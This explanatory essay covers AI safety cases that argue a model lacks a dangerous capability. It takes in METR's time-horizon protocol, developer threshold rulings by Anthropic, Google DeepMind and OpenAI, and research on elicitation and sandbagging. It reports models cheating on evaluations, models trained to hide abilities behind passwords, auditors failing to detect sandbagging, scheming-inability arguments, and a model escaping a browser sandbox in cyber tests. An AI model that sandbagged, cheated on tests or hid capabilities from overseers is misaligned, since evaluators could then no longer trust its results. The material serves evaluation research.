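The developer raises the score to allow for improvements that might be made after the test, then compares it with a threshold. METR didn't feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one bound that it considered very conservative. By this bound, if the measured horizon is under an hour, deploying the model or scaling it up by as much as four times is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. A model would score about an hour if it could do every task that takes a person up to an hour and no longer tasks. The margin of safety is the difference between tasks of that length and tasks that take people weeks. The 0.1% figure is METR's judgement and isn't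 derived in the protocol.

METR argues that average success rates suit most of its tasks, because these are routine steps and a model gathering resources on its own would have to string dozens of them together. If a plan has twelve steps and the model completes each one 10% of the time, with no retries, the whole plan works once in a trillion attempts. Some attackers need only one success in many attempts, so METR would treat a task like building a biological weapon differently, perhaps by giving the model ten times the resources and letting it divide them among several attempts.

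METR's standard for elicitation is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result. If a developer's team spends a month without getting much more out of the model, METR counts that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It concedes that the team might have missed a simple trick, and that progress elsewhere could make the gains easy later. Testers should also look at the pattern of failures. METR gives the example of a model that fails 30% of tasks lasting several minutes but completes 20% of month-long ones. Its time horizon would be 2.8 hours, but METR would assume this number is misleading.

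The protocol covers only some dangers. METR says these tests wouldn't detect the danger from a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers.

### Inability cases from 2025 and 2026

Many of the published safety cases are illustrations, though a few arguments concern real models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches an inability argument but does not claim that such an argument would be sound, even for near-term systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on earlier theoretical sketches and applies methods from older safety-critical industries to a case that covers both biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and models that only appear to share their developers' aims.

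In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The argument still holds if DeepMind is wrong about one ability, as long as the model really lacks the other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* weighed the failed tests much as in the Bayesian example, by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in ways that matter in deployment. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.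 They also pointed out that the company will be working to improve some of these abilities because they make a product more useful, and that DeepMind should specify what behaviour would make the case invalid.

In November 2025, METR published an argument of this kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the models that might follow it within six months. Its report lists the key assumptions beside what OpenAI had told METR about each. For example, OpenAI said that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements but assumed they were true. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist had already made METR more confident in its results for GPT-5.

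METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. This is a newer version of the time horizon, which METR calculates differently from the earlier one. Counting the model's cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks raised the figure to about five and a quarter hours. METR then projected OpenAI's past progress forward to get a pessimistic estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It set the upper bound at 20 hours to allow for other ways of making the projection.

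Finally, METR argued that a 20-hour model would still be too weak for the two dangers it was considering. One was a model that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR reasoned that this would take almost full automation of the engineering, because checking and correcting code probably takes people more than a tenth as long as writing it. The other was a model that acquires computing resources and defends them against attempts to shut it down, which would take much more reliability than METR expected a 20-hour model to have. METR added that models usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. It described the risk as very low if the trend held, but said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend.

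When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, the measurement central to this argument no longer worked. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

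METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents for signs of misalignment, assessing whether the developer's AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and measuring how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Only the last of these is mainly about capability. *Safety Cases* predicted in 2024 that developers would rely first on a model's inability to cause serious harm, then on controls around the model, and later on evidence that the model can be trusted.

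## What developers assert when they say a model lacks a capability

AI companies rarely claim that failed tests prove a model incapable of something. Instead, company staff weigh test scores with other evidence to judge whether the model has reached a threshold in the company's own policy, and the company publishes that judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes evidence from automated tests, trials of how much the model helped people with dangerous biology, and the opinions of experts who had tried to get harmful help from it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly calls its assessments "holistic".

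Developers accept that they can be wrong when they judge that a model lacks a capability. When they are in serious doubt, they strengthen safeguards, so the tests only have to show when there is reason to worry, not prove that the model is safe. This partly answers the objection that tests can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A mediocre test does limited damage if the company knows it is mediocre and acts accordingly. But the company that decides how much doubt there is also wants to sell the model, and outsiders often have little besides the company's wording to judge that doubt by.

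### Five statements

People use the following statements about a model almost interchangeably, though they commit the developer to quite different things.

| Statement | What it describes | What it commits the developer to |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed these tests | Particular runs in particular setups | Reporting those runs accurately |
| It scored below an indicative threshold | A score, compared with a mark that the developer chose for that test | Defending the choice of mark |
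| We judge it below the policy threshold | What the model can do for the people, or in the situations, that the policy covers | Defending every premise of the inability argument |
| We cannot rule the threshold out | The developer's evidence | Acting as though the model had reached the threshold until better evidence arrives |
| It has reached the threshold | What the model can do | Showing that the model meets the policy's definition, and keeping the safeguards that go with it |

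An indicative threshold is a score on a single test, often that of a good human expert, while a policy threshold describes an ability to cause harm in the world, which no single test measures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company treats Astra, which it released that September, as highly capable in biology even though the model fell short of the indicative threshold on one of the four relevant tests.

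"We cannot rule it out" is the easiest of these statements to misread, because it sounds like a reluctant admission that the model has the dangerous ability. A developer might rule out a threshold when it puts the chance that the model has reached it below 5%, and announce that the model has reached it only when that chance is above 95%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a failure on the weaker test left a 9% chance that the model had the ability, and a success raised the chance to 88%. This developer would have to say "we cannot rule it out" in both cases, even though the model probably lacks the ability in the first and probably has it in the second. A failure on the better test, which left a 1% chance, would let the developer rule it out.

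Real policies don't make the cut-offs this clear. In 2025 Anthropic required itself to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold but didn't put a number on "unlikely", so readers of a ruling can't tell how much doubt the company was willing to accept.

### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, sorted the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All its models at the time had to meet the baseline, ASL-2. A model needed some or all of the stricter ASL-3 protections if it reached certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

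To keep a new model at ASL-2 after a full round of testing, the company had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible ways of improving it advanced surprisingly fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) divides this argument into four parts:

1. Staff had to map the most likely and most serious threats, and argue that they had left out nothing that carried substantial risk.
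2. Tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and staff had to check that the failures weren't due to the design of the tests.
3. Researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers had to fail to get useful results, using a model without safety training, since attackers might bypass that training or steal the weights.
4. Staff had to make informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round.

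These requirements cover most of the premises of an inability argument. The forecast serves the same purpose as a safety margin's allowance for future gains, although Anthropic conceded that estimating those gains was very difficult. "Widely accessible" methods meant those available to a moderately resourced group, so the forecast didn't have to cover everything a government laboratory might invent. None of the four parts addresses how many trials the testers should run.

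Anthropic also labelled individual tests by the conclusion they could support. A rule-out test must use a task that any model with the dangerous capability could pass, like the single pool length, while a rule-in test must use one that only a model with that capability could pass, like the sea swim.

For example, Anthropic concluded that a model was below the policy's thresholds for automating AI research if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, since such a model can hardly replace an entry-level researcher. A model that passed might still be a poor researcher, so a pass obliged Anthropic only to start testing for the full threshold and to bring its security close to ASL-3.

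If Anthropic couldn't make the required argument, it had to act "as though" the model had passed the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as Barnett and Thiergart wanted, but Anthropic only had to upgrade its protections, not halt development. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but also couldn't rule out the risk.

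### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic first used this approach for a released model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 protections, but it didn't reach that conclusion for Opus 4. Anthropic explained in its report on the safeguards that Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

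In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't yet determined whether Opus 4 required the protections. It added them anyway, partly to get practice before it needed them. Software monitored prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its servers, to make it harder to steal a large model before anyone noticed. It planned to keep testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded the model was below the threshold.

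A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was slightly confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The commenter also wondered whether the wording meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. Users would notice little difference on the day of release, because the filters are the same either way. But Anthropic could justify removing precautionary safeguards with better evidence that the model lacks the capability, whereas if it had announced that the model could give the dangerous help, it would need to show that its own evidence was wrong. The precautionary wording also gives other companies and governments much less reason to act than such an announcement would.

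A developer that takes precautions at one capability threshold usually still has to argue that its model falls short of the next. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4. The next weapons threshold concerned substantial help to government weapons programmes that already had expert teams, which is much harder for a model to provide than help to a novice. By taking precautions when it was unsure about the lower threshold, Anthropic could base the release on a claim with a larger margin of safety.

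### Google DeepMind's alarms

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company places an alarm below each threshold rather than waiting until a model may have reached it. To set a threshold, the company analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and picks the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. It says that a model below the thresholds poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required". This is close to the simplest form of an inability argument, and it depends on the company having foreseen the important routes to harm.

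Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations. If the results reach an alert threshold, the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, Google may run the tests more often or move the alert threshold.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans will include stronger safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may just update the alert threshold, which is reasonable if it was set too low. Google therefore has to investigate when a model reaches the threshold, whereas under Anthropic's 2025 policy unresolved doubt led automatically to ASL-3. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini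 3.1 Pro has reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which by itself isn't a finding that the model has reached the critical level.

Google takes a different approach to models that speed up AI research. For misuse, it expects that others may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, so it concludes that the tests should be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, so for the research thresholds it may look at how much AI is accelerating its own work. This doesn't require a proxy task, but it can detect the acceleration only after it has started.

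The April 2026 update also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. This matters most when a company decides to move an alarm, because the published result would look the same whether its reasons were good or bad.

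### Why Anthropic moved away from rule-in and rule-out

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a capability threshold. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wouldn't have to rely on that conclusion alone.

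Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. In its explanation of version 3.0, the company wrote that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, hoping to settle the question. The trial's results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

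When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold, it added safeguards, which worked well enough inside the company. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, and an uncertain result turned out to be a poor argument for that.

Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because of ambiguity, but it also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and doubted that one company could achieve the higher-level safeguards alone. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. This weakens the link between a ruling on a model's capabilities and the safeguards that follow,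 at least for the more demanding ones.

Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold. It now puts less emphasis on whether a given test can rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall risk assessment, which it publishes every three to six months. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may say less about whether the model has crossed it. This saves effort on a question whose answer no longer changes what the company does. But outsiders also learn less about how much depends on the safeguards, which they would want to know if somebody found a way around them.

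To address the risk from misaligned models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. At first, the argument may rely heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on access and evidence about how the models tend to behave. *Safety Cases* predicted roughly this order.

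### Two thresholds in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic published its first system card under the new policy in April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 applies to models that could significantly help better-equipped groups, such as teams backed by experts, with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

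On the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes, which amounts to saying that it cannot rule this out. It found that Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts a lot of time, and it applied its filters and access controls. On CB-2, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview is below the threshold, writing that the model "does not pass".

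The CB-2 judgement rested mainly on what experts saw when they worked with the model. They found it very good at combining published research and much weaker when a problem needed a new approach. It overcomplicated plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. In a separate trial, neither the participating biologists nor the model working with tools produced a catastrophic plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. On a test of designing biological sequences, however, the model nearly matched leading specialists.

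Anthropic described the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model generally. The stated risk was lower for known weapons, even though the model might have crossed that threshold, because Anthropic was relying on its safeguards there. For new weapons, it was relying largely on the model's weaknesses. Readers who ranked the dangers by the capability rulings would therefore get the order backwards.

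Anthropic's "does not pass" judgment also depended on how it read its threshold. The company admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the relevant groups just by making them more productive. It applied a narrower reading, which required the model to offer something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match.

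It did so in May. In the July version, the threshold is the ability to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do from start to finish what would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if only the AI models of 2023 existed. The new definition gives testers a much better idea of what to look for, but Anthropic adopted it after making the ruling it matches. Anthropic was open about this, but somebody who read only the old threshold and the words "does not pass" would have misunderstood what the company was denying.

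### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's rulings on Astra show how a developer can go from being unsure about a model's capability to making a finding on it. The company's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the defenders don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

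On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI took these steps without having found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

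Some reporters kept the distinction between being unable to rule out a capability threshold and finding that a model had reached it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, quoted the words "cannot rule out", and the headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) included the word "may". The next day, iClarified published *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). The article's summary correctly reported that OpenAI couldn't rule the threshold out, but its headline reported a finding that OpenAI hadn't made.

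OpenAI made that finding on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and named several demonstrations:

- Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known flaws, though OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training.
- On a new set of 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack.
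- It compromised a well-defended browser. When the browser opened a web file, Astra's attack broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
- In a well-defended operating system, it found several flaws and combined them to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The perfect score can't have shown that the model crossed the threshold, which concerns flaws that nobody has reported. The browser and operating-system attacks come much closer to the policy's definition. They are existence proofs, which even people who distrust failed tests accept. Headlines could now report the crossing as a finding, as Kovacs (2026) did the next day in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. The iClarified headline, which appeared more than three weeks before OpenAI said it had the evidence, had turned out to be right.

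Even this finding involves some judgement, because the threshold requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems and the expert demonstrations OpenAI named involved one browser and one operating system. The system card adds a test on 22 pieces of software in which all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. This makes the ability look broad, although OpenAI doesn't rely on those programs alone to keep its own systems secure. Inferring from these results that Astra can attack "many" systems is a much smaller step than inferring from a list of failures that no attacker could do this.

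Because Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards during development and before launch. It judged that it had them and released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the cyber finding in announcing Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first, then expand access for people who defend computer systems.

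One developer may have a threshold for an ability that another doesn't, so when a developer reports that a model has crossed no threshold, readers need to know which ones that developer has set. By April, Mythos Preview had already found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic kept it from general release largely for that reason, but noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required this. Its 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks and only promised to keep assessing them. The card's rulings under the new policy cover four threats, and cyberattacks aren't among them.

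### Lower bounds and negative rulings

OpenAI still describes its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, as it did for o1. In the September 2026 card for Astra, it repeats the warning that further effort could bring out more capability than the tests revealed, and extends that warning to outsiders' tests.

In the same card, OpenAI concludes that Astra doesn't reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement and needn't be treated as Critical in biology. A lower bound on Astra's capabilities can't support these conclusions by itself. OpenAI also has to judge that the extra effort it warns about wouldn't take Astra over either threshold, which is a claim about the size of the elicitation gap. In biology, it bases its conclusion directly on Astra missing the marks on all four of the new Critical-level tests. The warning doesn't weaken the cyber finding, because a model that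 can do more than the tests showed would still be over the cyber threshold.

In some biology tests, OpenAI calculates what it calls a conservative upper bound by counting each refusal as a correct answer. This corrects for one way a score can understate ability, but the bound applies only to what the model would have scored on those questions in that setup.

Anthropic, by contrast, describes a similar number as an estimate of Mythos Preview's "capabilities ceiling". For its automated weapons tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. In the earlier notation, this score is the largest $p(s)$ among the setups in $T$, so it is still a lower bound.

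## Whether testers drew out the model's full ability

An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability assumes that the testers drew out at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker, or the model itself, could. The usual example of testers falling short is GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 5% to 100%. The original results support part of the conclusion people draw from this example.

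### GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One test used small programs with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory. The model had to write an input that changed a particular value in memory. It earned half a mark for changing the value and a full mark for moving it into a narrow range. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and Meta concluded that language models weren't yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

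Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought Meta's format was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps. The model could look up parts of the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger, and submit its answer to software that checked whether the attack had worked.

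They ran Meta's prompt again as well as their own system, with one attempt and with 20:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

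GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 1.00 with ten Naptime attempts. Extra attempts can't explain most of that score, because the model reached only 0.20 with 20 attempts using Meta's prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, since one Naptime attempt can contain 16 steps. Barnett and Thiergart describe the 5% as the share of flaws that the model exploited, but it is an average score that includes half marks. In Google's rerun, every success with Meta's prompt earned only half a mark. On Google's figures, GPT-4 Turbo went from fully exploiting none of the flaws to fully exploiting all of them, so the famous numbers understate the change.

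Glazunov and Brand changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debugger and how much from letting the model think. The gains also depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, and smaller models had trouble using several tools in sequence. Neither prompt told the model that it needed to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, a larger gain than all the tools had produced.

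In a second category, which covered more varied memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but these two scores aren't comparable because Glazunov and Brand had added software that makes memory errors show up more reliably as crashes. That software by itself doubled the single-attempt score. They also found that many of the programs had an easy crash that Meta hadn't intended. With that crash removed and 20 attempts each, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the simple prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, a gain of 23 points, compared with 80 on the buffer overflows.

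The Naptime case shows that a failed test can be almost worthless if the testers made little effort. Meta's format withheld the tools that any human attacker would use and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. The case is much weaker evidence of how far test results fall short of a model's full ability after a serious effort, and an argument that a model lacks an ability depends on that gap.

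### Gains measured on newer models

The AI Security Institute has measured how much extra computing helps recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers raised the limit on tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, to between 5 million and 100 million per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model to take in at once, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. It could also submit new answers after its first. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so the results are a lower bound on what extra computing can add.

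| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points | Still improving at the raised limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | A few models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
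| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a tester who stopped at the usual limit would have understated some models' scores by ten points or more.

The cybersecurity results matter most for dangerous capability tests. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they hit a limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a simulated 32-step network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level, apparently because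 it could go no further, and Mythos Preview had stopped near the top.

A curve that is still rising doesn't show where it will level off. Once it flattens, more tokens wouldn't help much in that setup, though better tools might make it rise again. The forecasting approach to upper bounds needs curves like these, and the ones for hacking show that testers haven't yet used enough tokens to see a ceiling. Testers can use the curves more confidently to assess attackers with limited money. If a gang can afford only 10 million tokens per attempt, its chances depend on the score at 10 million, not at a billion.

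Newer models made better use of large budgets and solved harder tasks with them, so a test that keeps the same limit may miss more of each new model's ability.

Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five tests in the table. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. The higher figure is more relevant to network attacks, where attackers usually get that feedback, but someone choosing between two laboratory methods may not get it for weeks.

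Testers also have to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, with predictions and methods published in advance. One had the model alternate between thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

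The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the results didn't support Starace's prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold.

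Starace cites earlier work that found a gap of similar size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

Gaps of 10 to 30 points are large enough to overturn a conclusion that a model lacks an ability if the safety margin was narrow, but not if it was wide. The gaps give testers a basis for choosing a margin, which they lacked when GPT-4 Turbo was the only well-known case. They are not an upper bound, because Starace tried three scaffolds and someone may invent a better one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recommends a more modest reading, in which a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the ability.

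### METR's guidelines

METR's guidelines on elicitation try to estimate what a moderate effort would get out of a model without making the testers do all of that work. The testers begin with basic training in following instructions and using tools, and they give the model at least a command line and room to reason. Then they sort the remaining failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The model might refuse on ethical grounds, wait for a human to confirm something, or hand in its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent.
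- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, for example, or lose track of information from earlier in the task.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. If a model runs out of budget because it checks every step, telling it to hurry might help on this task and hurt on the next.

Testers use one set of tasks for practice and keep another for the final test. On the practice tasks, they must address every spurious failure and at least the five most important causes of failure. If a spurious failure appears in the final test, they either fix it and rerun the task or count the run as a success. Real failures in the final test still count as failures. Testers can treat a tradeoff as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.

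Testers can allow for ability they missed by counting spurious failures as successes, which can raise a score substantially. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious, its adjusted score is 82%. That proportion of spurious failures is plausible, since METR thought that about 70% of o1's remaining failures looked spurious.

The guidelines also call for testers to declare that their safety margin covers future progress and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking these declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what people eventually achieve. This would make the declarations testable, but it helps only if someone funds the second team.

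Outsiders can read the records of failed runs to check whether testers sorted them correctly. If excluding faulty runs lowers the score a lot, somebody may be gaming the test.

When METR wrote the guidelines, it hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations informed guesses. The method also relies on testers being able to tell which kind of failure they are seeing. A tester can recognize a refusal, but if a model could solve a problem and gives a plausible wrong answer instead, the tester will probably count this as a real failure.

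### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers need a model whose true ability they know to measure how often elicitation misses an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to use its full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. They then tried to recover that score without the password.

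The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the hidden abilities included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked abilities on other kinds, including abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden behind a different password.

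Poor examples, taken from a weaker model, worked less well. They raised performance above the weaker model's level but often left it well below the true ability, however many examples the researchers used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. This often recovered most of the ability if the model's starting answers weren't too bad, but it was less reliable than training on good examples.

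These experiments concern only abilities the model already had. They don't measure what tools or a better scaffold would add, or what the model could learn from a large training run. The researchers also point out that a password lock differs from the ways elicitation fails naturally.

In that study the researchers knew which models they had locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise, a contest between two teams from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Three were honest and two hid some ability, one across many tests and the other on a single set of hacking puzzles. The other team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

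For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could prompt the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. Tools that read internal activity pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly.

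This was mainly a failure of detection rather than elicitation. A single correct example of the test task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors missed the model that hid its hacking ability because they ran out of time to set up training on tasks that used tools. When Taylor and colleagues did that training after the contest, the model improved by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from the password. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved after training too, in one case by 10 points on a science test, so a gain didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

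This matters less to a developer who wants an upper bound than it did to the auditors, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do and doesn't have to find out why it did badly before. The near-term recommendation is therefore to train the model on the test task itself rather than depend on detecting sandbagging.

Training on other tasks was much less dependable. It raised the scores of the model that sandbagged broadly but did almost nothing for the model that hid only its hacking ability. Adding random noise to the weights also worked less well than first reported. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that noise could raise a sandbagging model's score and reliably distinguish it from an ordinary one. In the later contest models, the best score with noise was about 9% above the normal score on tasks where a model was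 sandbagging, and about 4% above it on tasks where the model wasn't. The difference was too small and inconsistent to be much use.

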